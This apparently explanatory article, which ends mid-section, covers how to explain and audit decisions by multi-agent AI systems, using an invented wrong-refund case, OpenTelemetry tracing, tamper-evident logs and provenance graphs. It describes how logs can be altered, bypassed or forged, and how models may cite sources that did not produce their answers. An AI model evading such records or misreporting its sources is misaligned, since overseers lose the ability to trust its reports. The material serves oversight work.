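# Explaining decisions made by systems of AI models, tools and retrieval

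## What there is to explain when many components produce one decision

Explaining an AI decision means saying afterwards why a system produced a particular output or took a particular action. Researchers in explainable AI developed most of their methods for single models, such as a classifier that takes in a loan application or an X-ray and returns one answer. The explanation relates that answer to parts of the input. Many AI decisions now come from software with several components. A company that automates its customer service, for example, may use software in which a language model can search documents, look up orders, hand parts of the job to other models and make payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives updating a customer database and making a payment as examples of what such software can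 do. If a payment is wrong, an explanation has to cover everything in the software that led to it.

### The parts of a scaffolded system

A scaffolded system (also called an "agentic system" or "compound AI system") is one or more language models joined by ordinary code to tools, document search, memory and each other. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2026), a survey of more than 220 papers, represents such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, and D is the design that connects them. D specifies which component calls which, in what order, and what passes between them. It is easy to overlook because it is mostly plain code and settings, but it determines what each model can use when it produces an answer.

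A language model works only from its trained weights and its context, which is the text that the surrounding code supplies for each call. To do anything other than write text, it needs a tool, which is a function that the code can run for it. The model writes a request to use the tool, the code runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer context. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, this loop continues until it meets an exit condition, such as a final answer, an error or a maximum number of turns. Most people use "agent" to mean a model running in a loop like this with its own instructions and tools. The guide sorts tools into those that fetch data, those that act (by updating a record, for example), and other agents, which a model can call as if they were tools.

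Document search usually follows a standard procedure called retrieval-augmented generation, which Chen and colleagues describe. Software cuts the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It converts the query in the same way, picks the few chunks whose vectors are most similar to the query's, and puts their text into the model's context. The similarity score doesn't depend on whether a document is still in force. An old refund policy and its replacement probably share most of their wording, so they will score about the same, and the search may return the old one unless somebody has removed it or built a filter to exclude it. Memory is also stored text, from earlier conversations or other sources, that the code can put into a context later.

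In bigger systems, a model or program called the orchestrator splits a task, delegates the parts and combines the results. A subagent is a model instance that carries out a delegated part with its own context. IMDA lists three simple arrangements: agents work in sequence, a supervisor calls specialists as it needs them, or agents in a "swarm" work at the same time and hand tasks to one another.

When a subagent has its own context, the component that makes the final decision may never have received the evidence for it. According to the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the parent model can pass information to a subagent only through the prompt it writes. The subagent's searches and their results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message comes back. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives a sensible reason for this separation. Without it,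 a side task would flood the main conversation with search results and file contents that nobody will use again.

A step in a run is one action by one component, such as a message, a search or a tool call. A trace is the ordered record of a run's steps, with their inputs and outputs where the software captured them.

### A refund that should not have gone out

An invented case shows how a decision passes through these parts. A retailer uses a scaffolded system with a supervising orchestrator to handle refunds, and one run goes like this:

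1. A customer asks for $480 back, and the orchestrator delegates the request to a policy subagent.
2. The policy subagent searches the company's documents and retrieves a superseded policy page.
3. It reports to the orchestrator that the policy allows the refund, and links the page.
4. The orchestrator reads a memory note about the customer. The note is harmless: this customer prefers email to phone calls.
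5. A checker, a second subagent whose job is to confirm that the page is current, approves.
6. The orchestrator calls the payment tool and issues a $480 refund that the current policy forbids.

The task is realistic. OpenAI gives refund approval in customer service as an example of a nuanced decision that suits an agent better than fixed rules.

At step 6, the orchestrator's context holds a report in favour of the refund, a link, an irrelevant note and an approval. Unless it opened the link, it never had the policy text. Paying was a fairly reasonable output given that context, and the problem started four steps earlier. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which an error may constrain the reasoning two steps later, affect the choice of tool four steps later, and surface as a failure only seven steps later.

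### Five questions about one refund

"Why did the system issue the refund?" runs together at least five questions, and they need different evidence.

- What happened? This asks which components ran, in what order, with what inputs and outputs. For instance, did the checker open the page, or did it approve on the strength of the subagent's report?
- What influenced the decision? An item influences a decision if it helped cause it.
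- What supported the decision? An item supports a decision if it is good evidence for it.
- Which step caused the bad outcome?
- Who must answer for it?

Influence and support are the easiest pair to confuse. The superseded page influenced the refund but is not evidence that the refund was due. The current policy page is the best evidence available, but its contents influenced nothing because no component retrieved it. The memory note plainly supports nothing, but a reviewer cannot tell from reading it whether it influenced the orchestrator, because models sometimes respond to details that a person would ignore. The link can also mislead a reviewer. The old page does allow the refund, so a reviewer who compares the subagent's report with the page it cites will find that they match.

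The question of what caused the refund may have more than one right answer, even for someone who knows everything about the run. The refund would not have happened if the subagent had retrieved the current page, or if the checker had caught the error. Both failures trace back to someone leaving the old page in the search index, which is not a step in the run. Who is accountable depends on these causes and also on roles, contracts and legal duties.

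A developer, an auditor and the customer each need different information. The developer has to prevent a recurrence, so mostly needs the sequence of events, the influences on the decision and the step at fault. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who build multi-agent systems at one large technology company. One wanted to see what an agent had in its context at every moment, because "that's where some corruption could happen". Another listed the basics as what information the agents fetched and why, how they picked a tool, and an audit log of their interactions with each other.

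An auditor wants to establish whether the company followed its own rules, so support and responsibility come first, backed by a record of what happened. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, of whom 76.1% rated audit trails of agents' logic and sources as critical or highly critical. Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance products, and the survey measures what executives want, which may differ from what would help them. In ten interviews, they also found a more specific requirement, a record of the permissions an agent held when it made a decision. In the refund case, that record would show whether the orchestrator had authority to pay out $480 without a person's approval.

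The customer may learn of the mistake only when the retailer asks for the money back. They need to know which rule applied, why the company first decided otherwise, and who can reconsider. A list of tool calls is not much use for that. The builders whom Naik and colleagues interviewed tended to favour giving users plain summaries and clear statements of a system's limits, but the study included nobody who had been subject to an automated decision. Naik and colleagues also warn that the detail a developer needs can overwhelm users, while a simplified version can leave out what a compliance audit needs. So one explanation probably cannot serve all three readers.

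### Why scoring the inputs does not answer them

The best-known tools of explainable AI are feature-attribution methods, which score each part of a model's input for its contribution to the output. LIME does this by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one input. SHAP uses the Shapley value, which divides an effect among causes by averaging what each one adds over all combinations of the others.

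If a developer applied one of these methods to the orchestrator's last call in the refund run, the highest score would likely go to the statement in the subagent's report that the policy allows the refund. That score would be correct, but it would barely help the developer find the mistake, which is in earlier text that was never part of this call's input.

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) formalize this contrast and test it. A static predictor computes y = f(x), and an explanation relates the single output y to the input x. An agent's run is a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes and o is the observation it receives. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory, so explaining any single output may not be enough to explain a failure.

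Their static test used job advertisements, which two small classifiers sorted into IT and non-IT jobs. The measure was stability: if the input changes slightly, does the ranking of influential words stay the same? For a logistic regression on word frequencies the rank correlation was 0.86, and for a small neural network it was 0.61. Words such as "software" pushed towards IT and "accounting" pushed away, as one would hope. (Stability is a weaker property than correctness. A method can produce the same wrong ranking every time.)

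In a test of agents, OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks from the TAU-bench benchmark. A GPT-5 model then read the trace of each run, without knowing the outcome, and marked whether the agent had violated each of six behavioural rules. The clearest sign of failure was inconsistent state tracking, meaning that the agent lost track of the situation during the run. Runs with this violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

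Chaduvula and colleagues combined the two approaches in a bridging experiment. They reduced each airline run to its six yes-or-no marks, trained a logistic regression to predict success from the marks, and applied SHAP to the regression. The table shows the violation rates alongside the average size of the SHAP scores.

| Rule | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs | Average size of SHAP score |
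|---|---|---|---|
| Actions fit the goal | 63% | 42% | 0.473 |
| State tracking is consistent | 53% | 19% | 0.422 |
| Tool calls are correct | 32% | 45% | 0.415 |
| Choice of tool is right | 26% | 29% | 0.122 |
| Agent notices and recovers from errors | 68% | 68% | 0.115 |
| Agent keeps to a coherent plan | 21% | 13% | 0.090 |

The SHAP ranking reasonably summarizes what goes with success and failure across 50 runs, but it is a poor guide to any single run. For example, correct tool calls rank third, although incorrect calls were more common in the runs that succeeded. The researchers suggest that such errors are often minor and recoverable. SHAP also produces scores for each run, but these explain the regression's prediction about the run, and the regression never had access to the steps. A retailer could apply the same method to a thousand refund runs and learn that outdated pages are among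 the factors most closely associated with wrong refunds. That would be useful, but it would not show what went wrong in this $480 case.

The experiment's sample is small, and with six rules and 50 runs, one large gap is only suggestive. The published rates also imply 31 successes and 19 failures, whereas the paper's own tally lists 28 and 22. A second benchmark, of web-browsing tasks, had only two successes in 33 attempts, too few to compare successes with failures. A model assigned the marks and the findings are correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, so the trace-based method does not establish causes either. They also did not study multi-agent coordination or persistent memory, both of which the refund system has. They did not run SHAP on the agent's individual decisions, though they think this could be informative if shown with the agent's state and the options it had at the time.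 The argument about trajectories seems right, and it supports the case against feature attribution here more than the numbers do.

Zhu and colleagues, who argue for explanations at the level of the whole system, also object to using SHAP on its components. With n components, the Shapley calculation requires a result for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of components present and absent. The refund system has five components (the orchestrator, policy subagent, document search, memory and checker), which makes 32 combinations. Many of them make no sense, because without the orchestrator nothing issues or refuses a refund.

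This objection is sound against deleting components, but an investigator can instead leave every component in place and change what one of them delivers, by swapping the superseded page for the current one or blanking the memory note. Each of these variants has a well-defined outcome. Work on *trajectory attribution* shifts attribution towards what components deliver. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) defines the task as ranking the earlier parts of a run, including user instructions, retrieved text, tool outputs and memory contents, by their contribution to a given behaviour. Attribution can therefore still be used on scaffolded systems, provided that it scores parts of the run. Even a perfect ranking would answer only the question about influence. If the superseded page ranked first, someone would still have to find out that it was superseded.

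All of this requires a trace. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a method that uses only the logged trace, so it can work across different agent designs and tools, but it cannot recover anything that wasn't logged. If the retailer's software kept the checker's approval but no record of the pages it opened, nobody could tell from that log whether the checker looked at the policy.

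## Recording a run so that it can be explained later

Most tools for monitoring AI agents now use a version of distributed tracing, the usual technique for reconstructing events across many components. Engineers had to do this long before AI agents existed. For example, one click on a shopping site can set off requests to dozens of programs, and when the page fails to load, engineers have to find out which program caused the failure.

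### Spans and the identifiers that join them

A span is the record of one timed operation, such as a model call or a search. It has a name, start and end times, and any number of named fields. It also has its own ID, the ID of the span that started it (its parent), and a trace ID that every span in the run shares. Software can use the parent IDs to rebuild the run as a tree.

For the refund, it works like this:

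1. The customer's request arrives. The tracing code generates a trace ID and opens a span for the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator delegates to the policy subagent. The tracing code opens a span for that delegation, with the same trace ID and with the orchestrator's span as its parent.
3. If the subagent runs on another machine, the code adds the trace ID and the current span's ID to the request it sends there, usually in a standard format called W3C Trace Context.
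4. Tracing code on the other machine reads both identifiers and attaches its own spans to the same tree.

Ordinary code passes the identifiers along, a process engineers call context propagation (unrelated to a model's context). No model needs to see the identifiers, so the system can record all of a subagent's searches under the right run even if the subagent received only a short prompt from its parent.

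If one component drops the identifiers, the next one starts a new trace. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) describes this problem with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The agent's software and the tool's server produced separate traces, with nothing linking them. An investigator would have to match the two by timestamp, which is unreliable when a retailer is handling many refunds at once.

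With the identifiers intact, the refund run looks roughly like this (leaving out a few model calls between tools):

```
invoke_agent refund-orchestrator       span 01
├── chat                               span 02  delegates the request
├── invoke_agent policy-subagent       span 03
│   ├── chat                           span 04  writes a search query
│   ├── retrieval company-policies     span 05  returns the superseded page
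│   └── chat                           span 06  reports that the policy allows it
├── execute_tool read_memory           span 07  returns the note about email
├── invoke_agent checker               span 08
│   ├── execute_tool open_page         span 09  exists only if the checker opened the page
│   └── chat                           span 10  approves
├── chat                               span 11  requests the payment
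└── execute_tool issue_refund          span 12  pays $480
```

The branches show which operation started which, but not how information passed between operations. Span 11, for example, depended heavily on the page from span 05, even though the two are on different branches. Recording that dependence requires provenance relations as well as parent identifiers.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

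The span names in the tree come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared formats for this kind of record. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry set up a group for generative AI in April 2024. The group's conventions define operations such as `chat` for a model call, `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool` and `retrieval`, and list the fields each span should include.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every field a requirement level, from "Required" down to "Opt-In", and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, also from OpenTelemetry, does the same for agents. The table applies the April 2026 text to the refund run. The last column lists information an investigator would want that has no standard field.

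| Span | Recorded without opting in, where available | Recorded only after opting in | No standard field |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Agent's name, ID and version; conversation ID | Messages given to the agent | Who authorized the agent, and its limits |
| `chat` | Provider; model requested and model that responded; temperature; token counts | System instructions; input and output messages; tool definitions | Version of the system instructions |
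| `retrieval` | ID of the data source | Search query; ID and relevance score of each document | Version of each document, and whether it is in force |
| `execute_tool` | Tool's name, type and description; ID of the call | Arguments and result | Tool's version; whether a rule or a person permitted the call |

With the default settings, span 05 would show that the subagent searched the company's policies, but not which page the search returned. Span 12 would show that the orchestrator called the refund tool, but not the amount of the refund. To record these details, someone at the retailer has to switch on the third column before the run.

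OpenTelemetry labelled these conventions "Development" in April 2026, so names and structures could still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that in June, with version 1.42.0, the project moved them from its core conventions to their own repository. They kept the "Development" label, and the new repository had no official release as of August 21. The conventions there cover more, including operations for planning and memory.

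The changes affect anyone who reads a trace later. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing tools that followed version 1.36 or earlier should keep their old field names unless a user switches to the new ones. In a system whose parts come from different suppliers, the model's provider might appear as `gen_ai.system` in one span and `gen_ai.provider.name` in the next, and a search for either name would miss the calls recorded under the other. The version of the conventions is worth saving with the trace.

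Somebody also has to add code to each agent framework to produce the spans a convention describes, and maintain that code as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this takes "substantial engineering time" for every new framework, and describes a trial in which AI agents do much of the work and engineers review it. Some providers now supply part of the record themselves. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began a public beta that exports OpenTelemetry traces from its platform. Until coverage is complete, a missing span is ambiguous. If the trace has no span 09, either the checker never opened the page or nobody had added tracing to the tool that opens pages.

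The authorization gap in the table's last column is probably the most serious for an auditor. TinyFish, which makes web agents, observes that the agent fields identify the software that ran but not who authorized it to act, under what constraints, or whether those constraints held. There is also no standard event for a person's approval, and no way to link an approval to the action approved. The executives Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted this record of permissions.

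*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes an event format that would fill much of the gap. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which rules the software checked and their versions, who approved the action and what prompt the approver saw, what actually ran, and what changed as a result. It also records the sources, the code versions and the chain of delegation behind the action, including how much authority each agent passed on.

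Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for the safety check on a destructive command and got 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A query on the structured field returned only the relevant one. They acknowledge that the comparison partly reflects the search tool, and a mature logging product would presumably do better than a plain text search.

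### What usually goes missing

Even when a team has switched on content capture, some things tend to be absent when an investigator needs them.

- The full input to each model call. OpenTelemetry allows tracing code to filter or truncate messages, and the passage that mattered may be in the part it cut. Without the orchestrator's complete input at span 11, nobody can say what it had in front of it when it paid.
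- The system prompt. Developers revise these often. A log that stores only a prompt's name leads the investigator to today's wording, which may already include a fix for the problem under investigation.
- Model and tool versions. A request for "gpt-4o" may get its answer from a dated version such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", so the log needs both names. Tools change too. If the page-opening tool started serving a cached copy last Tuesday, its name would be the same before and after.
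- Memory as it stood when the model read it. The note about email might have said something else on the day of the refund. An identifier for the note is not enough if a later conversation can overwrite the text, and the same goes for a policy page that somebody edits in place. The log needs either a copy of the text or a hash, a kind of fingerprint that shows whether the text has changed since.
- The model's reasoning. A provider may return only a summary of what a model wrote before answering, or nothing at all. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of standard fields, includes a count of the tokens a model spent on reasoning, so a trace can show that the checker produced 900 tokens of reasoning without containing a word of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out on purpose. It varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's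 contract may forbid logging it.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, measured how complete an experimental recording system's records were. For each of ten test scenarios, he listed the kinds of evidence that a full record should contain. The system recorded every expected model call and MCP tool call, but its average completeness across all the kinds of evidence was only 0.652 (95% confidence interval ±0.064), because it didn't yet capture whole categories of event. A log can therefore contain every expected call and still lack about a third of the expected evidence. The 0.652 figure depends on his own list and on one system, so it is little guide to how complete a typical company's logs are.

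### How much to keep

There are decent reasons not to record everything. Prompts and outputs are long, so storing them costs money. In customer service, they are also full of names, addresses and order histories. Engineers who debug the software need access to the traces, but most of them have no legitimate reason to read customers' messages.

OpenTelemetry therefore describes three arrangements. The default is to record no content. The second is to put the content on the spans, which it considers suitable mainly for testing before release, or where volumes are manageable and the storage complies with privacy rules. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends the third, which is to store the content separately, with its own access controls, and put a reference to it on the span. The third looks right for the refund system, though in the April text the explanation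 of how to write the reference was still marked "TODO".

A less obvious problem is that tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding out why a service is slow, because slow requests are much alike, but it is useless for explaining a particular $480 refund if that run was left out. A reasonable compromise would be for the retailer to hold each run's content until the run ends, then keep all of it if the run called the payment tool and only the default fields otherwise. It would need to store that content for as long as a customer can dispute the decision, which may be much longer than engineers keep traces for debugging. The law may set a minimum too, since the EU's AI Act requires automatic event logging for high-risk systems.

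Two techniques reduce the conflict with privacy. The first is to redact sensitive data before storing it. In a test of NovaFabric, its rules removed all 14 types of password and access key that Seyedkazemi Ardebili had planted and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. Credentials have recognizable formats, though, unlike a customer's account of a medical problem. The second technique is to encrypt each event with a separate key, as Agent Flight Recorder does. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot work out the others.

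Deletion is harder with this design. The software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so destroying an event's key doesn't erase the event while the batch key still exists. Destroying the batch key makes the rest of the batch unreadable too, unless the operator re-encrypts it first. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this kind of erasure satisfies European data-protection law. They say that depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveals.

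### Making changes to the record detectable

Most traces are stored in ordinary databases. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that an administrator can alter or delete entries there without detection. This matters a good deal when the customer and the retailer disagree about what happened and the retailer holds the only log, though it makes little difference when a team is debugging its own software.

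A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns any data into a string of fixed length (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same data always gives the same hash, and it should be infeasible to find different data with that hash.

In a hash chain, each entry eᵢ includes the hash of the entry before it, H(eᵢ₋₁). If someone at the retailer edits entry 5, the document search, so that it appears to have returned the current policy, it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 6. The culprit can correct that hash, but this changes entry 6, so every later entry needs correcting too. Anyone outside the retailer who had kept a later hash would notice. If nobody outside has one, the culprit can recompute the whole chain without leaving a sign. The last entry can also be changed without causing a mismatch, because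 no later entry contains its hash.

Checking a single entry in a Merkle tree takes little computation. The software hashes the entries in a batch, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, called the root. To prove that an entry belongs under a given root, the retailer needs to supply only one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, which is seven hashes for a batch of 100. It could prove that the payment entry is in the log without disclosing any other customer's run. Agent Flight Recorder also chains the batches together. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, the recorder computes Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where ‖ joins two strings, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

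Whoever controls the log can still recompute all of this, so the log also needs a check that they don't control. A digital signature lets anyone with the public key confirm that the holder of the matching private key signed a given root, but that holder can also sign a second, rewritten version. For a trusted timestamp, an independent authority signs the hash together with the time. If the retailer rewrites its log after the customer complains, it cannot get a timestamp for the new version from before the complaint. Outside anchoring means publishing the root somewhere the operator cannot alter it, such as a blockchain or a public append-only log run by someone else.

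To test how much each layer adds, Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often their verifier detected the tampering. A "fork" is a second, internally consistent version of the log that splits off from the original.

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle tree added | With anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
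| Edit an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap entries | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain detected every edit and deletion except those to the final entry, as the theory predicts. The results mostly follow from the design, but they confirm that the prototype works.

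It also added little overhead. With every layer on, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the layers added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. (The paper gives the full 48 microseconds as added latency, but that is true only compared with not logging at all.) About one event in a hundred closes a batch, and those took up to about 30 milliseconds. A model call often takes a second or more, so a user would not notice either delay. On five real traces from a coding agent, containing only 38 events in total, the extra time was about 14 microseconds. The researchers project that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

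Most companies probably don't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping authority or a public log may be better where both sides have agreed on an auditor. They think a blockchain could be justified when organizations in dispute never agreed on whom to trust, for instance if one company's agent had delegated work to another's. They didn't test their system against these simpler alternatives.

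### Why an unaltered record can still be incomplete or wrong

These methods protect only what reaches the log. If the payment tool has a second entry point that the recorder doesn't cover, a payment made through it will be missing from the log, yet the log will still pass every check. Chained batches reveal when a whole batch is missing, but none of these methods can detect an event that the software never recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest sending every tool call through a gateway on secure hardware that can prove which code it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built the gateway.

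An entry can also be false when it is written. Whoever holds the signing key can sign a fabricated record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check in NovaFabric would detect it. Once an attacker controls the machine that writes the log, only the entries from before the break-in can be trusted.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental protocol for recording individual AI decisions, defines three levels of assurance. At the first, a record is well formed and its hashes are consistent, but a forger could produce such a record. At the second, it is signed with a key that the verifier accepts. At the third, an independent witness has also vouched for the latest point in the chain, so nobody can remove the end of the chain undetected. None of these levels establishes that the reported event took place.

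The log of the refund run could mislead even if nobody forged it. It would accurately record the subagent's statement that the policy allows the refund, but the statement would still be wrong. It would also record the checker's approval, but that wouldn't show that the checker had checked anything. AIREP deals with part of this problem by keeping four kinds of record separate: the decision, the instruction sent, the action a component reports having carried out, and the effect somebody observed afterwards. A "success" message from the payment tool records only a reported action, so an observed effect is still needed to show whether $480 left the retailer's account.

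AIREP also records whether an effect was observed by the component that acted or by an independent one. Independent records are often available outside the agent system. The bank's statement would show whether the money moved. The document server probably keeps its own access log. If that log is complete and has no request from the checker during the run, the checker approved the page without opening it.

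## Tracing which documents, memories and messages fed a decision

A provenance graph links every item to the step that produced it and the steps that received it. The trace of the refund run lacks these links. With them, an investigator can see what information reached the payment step.

### From a trace to a provenance graph

The usual vocabulary for these graphs is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published as a standard in 2013. PROV has three kinds of node:

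- An entity is a piece of data, such as a page, a message or a payment record.
- An activity is a process that happens over time, such as a search or a model call.
- An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity. It can be a person, an organization or a program, so the term is wider than "AI agent".

The main relations are `used` (an activity used an entity), `wasGeneratedBy` (an activity produced an entity) and `wasDerivedFrom` (one entity came from another, as a summary comes from a page). These three point from a result towards its origins. Two more relations connect activities (`wasAssociatedWith`) and entities (`wasAttributedTo`) to agents.

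If the trace includes content, software can build most of the graph automatically:

1. It creates an activity for each span.
2. It creates an entity for each input and output. When the same item appears in two spans, with the same ID or hash, it creates only one entity.
3. It adds a `used` link for each input and a `wasGeneratedBy` link for each output.
4. It connects each activity to the component that ran it.

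The second step is what joins the branches of the trace. The policy subagent's report is the output of span 06 and part of the input to span 11, so it becomes a single entity between them. Reading back from the refund gives this graph, slightly simplified:

```
$480 refund
└─ generated by issue_refund (span 12), which used
   └─ payment request
      └─ generated by the orchestrator's model call (span 11), which used
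         ├─ customer's request
         ├─ subagent's report
         │  └─ generated by the subagent's model call (span 06), which used
         │     └─ retrieved passage
         │        └─ generated by document search (span 05), which used
         │           ├─ search query
         │           └─ superseded policy page
         ├─ memory note about email
         └─ checker's approval
            └─ generated by the checker's model call (span 10), which used
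               ├─ subagent's report
               └─ policy page (only if span 09 exists)
```

The graph makes it much easier to notice that the orchestrator's two apparent reasons to pay, a report and an approval, may not be independent. If span 09 doesn't exist, the approval was based on the report alone and gave the orchestrator no separate reason to pay. The graph omits the current policy page because nothing in the run used it, so an investigator has to know to look for that page elsewhere.

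PROV is older than language-model agents and has no terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It defines an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and tool executions and model invocations as types of activity. Each invocation uses a prompt and a particular model, and generates a response. If a tool's action relied on a model's output, a `wasInformedBy` link connects the tool execution to that invocation. The software collects all this while the system runs, once a developer has marked each tool's function and wrapped the code that calls the model.

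They demonstrated the design on a metal 3D-printing workflow from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, sensors measure the part, a physics model predicts the effects of different control decisions, a program scores the predictions, and an agent prompts GPT-4o to choose. Each choice feeds into the next, so a mistake can spread through later layers. One of their five sample queries traces where erroneous data came from and how it spread. It starts from a faulty decision and goes back through the tool execution, GPT-4o's response and the physics model's output to the sensor data, then forward to every later result that the decision affected.

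This preliminary demonstration used an imitation of the real workflow, whose live link between sensors and simulation was unfinished. Souza and colleagues didn't measure how often such queries find the true source of an error. The forward query would still be useful to the retailer, which could start from the superseded page and list every other refund that drew on it.

Investigators may not need to write these queries themselves. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, describe a chat agent that translates plain-language questions into database queries. The model may get a query wrong, so the query is worth keeping with the answer.

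### Influence and support as separate relations

In the graph, the note about email and the subagent's report both have a `used` link to span 11. This link means only that the software supplied the item. It doesn't show whether the item affected the decision or was a good reason to pay.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, proposes nine relations that separate these questions. Some come directly from PROV and others refine it. Support and Contradict are new, because PROV records how things were produced but does not compare their contents.

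| Relation | When it holds | Example from the refund | How an investigator can establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied an item to a step | The orchestrator's last call used the email note | From the log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | Document search generated the retrieved passage | From the log |
| Update | An item replaced an earlier version in the same place | A later session overwrites the email note | From the log if the store keeps versions, otherwise by inference |
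| Trigger | A step happened because of an item or another step | The customer's request started the orchestrator | From the log if code starts the step automatically, otherwise by running again |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item or another step | The amount paid depended on the customer's request | By running again with a change, or by tracking information flow |
| Derive | One text is a transformation of another | The subagent's report derived from the superseded page | By comparing texts, or from the agent's own statement |
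| Support | One text, taken as given, is good reason to accept another | The superseded page supports the statement that the policy allows the refund | By a reader's judgement, or from the agent's own statement |
| Contradict | Two texts cannot both be true of the same time | The current page contradicts that statement | As for Support |
| Invalidate | Newer evidence with enough authority makes an item unusable | The current page, once an investigator finds it, invalidates that statement | As for Support, with dates and authority |

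A source can support a statement without being good evidence overall, because the test for support assumes that the source's content is correct. The superseded page therefore passes the test. Only the current page, through the last two relations, shows that the subagent's statement was wrong.

A reader can judge Support from two texts alone, without knowing anything about the run. Trigger and Depend-on usually require an experiment, because they concern what would have happened otherwise. Wang and colleagues describe a tool output that changes an agent's decision without justifying it. This should be recorded as Use and Depend-on, but not Support. A false memory can likewise trigger an action without justifying it.

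Wang and colleagues argue that a team that wants better explanations would waste its effort by recording everything in finer detail, down to individual tokens, because no level of detail in a log reveals Depend-on or Support. They would keep logging at the level of steps and spend the money on the ability to rerun a system and on agreed rules for judging support. Those rules have to fix in advance how strong a reason must be, or two reviewers of the same refund could reasonably disagree.

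The survey reports three gaps. Few systems use detailed provenance for more than one purpose, such as checking claims, debugging and enforcing safety rules. None of the 25 entries in its benchmark catalogue tests the complete chain from evidence, tools and memory to the final action and any repair. The survey also found no reported protection against later changes to traces in the systems it compares.

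The second gap is the best supported, because the survey derives it from a published rating of each benchmark. The first gap comes from a table that lists only each system's main purpose, so it may understate what some systems do. The third gap partly reflects which systems were compared, since the comparison does not include Agent Flight Recorder, which does have such protection. The researchers found the works they reviewed by following citations from 15 starting works, and no second person rated them independently.

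### Why a correct citation may not explain an answer

A citation is an agent's own statement that a source supports what it wrote. Reading the source can show whether it does, but even if it does, the model may have produced the sentence from something else.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), call a citation faithful only if the answer causally depended on the cited document. In their example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin", then look for a retrieved document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct, but the document had no part in producing the answer. They call this post-rationalization.

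A correct citation may be enough for a customer who wants to know which rule applies, but a developer who wants to prevent a recurrence needs to know whether the cited page influenced the decision. If the policy subagent had approved the refund based on patterns learned in training and then attached the old page, removing that page from the index would not prevent the same error.

### Measuring influence by removing passages

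Context attribution estimates how parts of a model's context influenced its answer by removing them and measuring how the answer's probability changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from checking whether sources support the answer, using the example of a model that misreads a fact. A support check finds no source for the resulting statement, but context attribution should find the passage that the model misread.

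Let C be the context, divided into sources s₁ to s_d (documents or sentences, for example), let Q be the query, and let R be the answer the model gave. The simplest score is leave-one-out, which removes one source at a time:

```
LOO(j) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s_j, Q)
```

A large positive score means the answer becomes much less likely without source j. A score near zero means the source made little difference while all the others were present.

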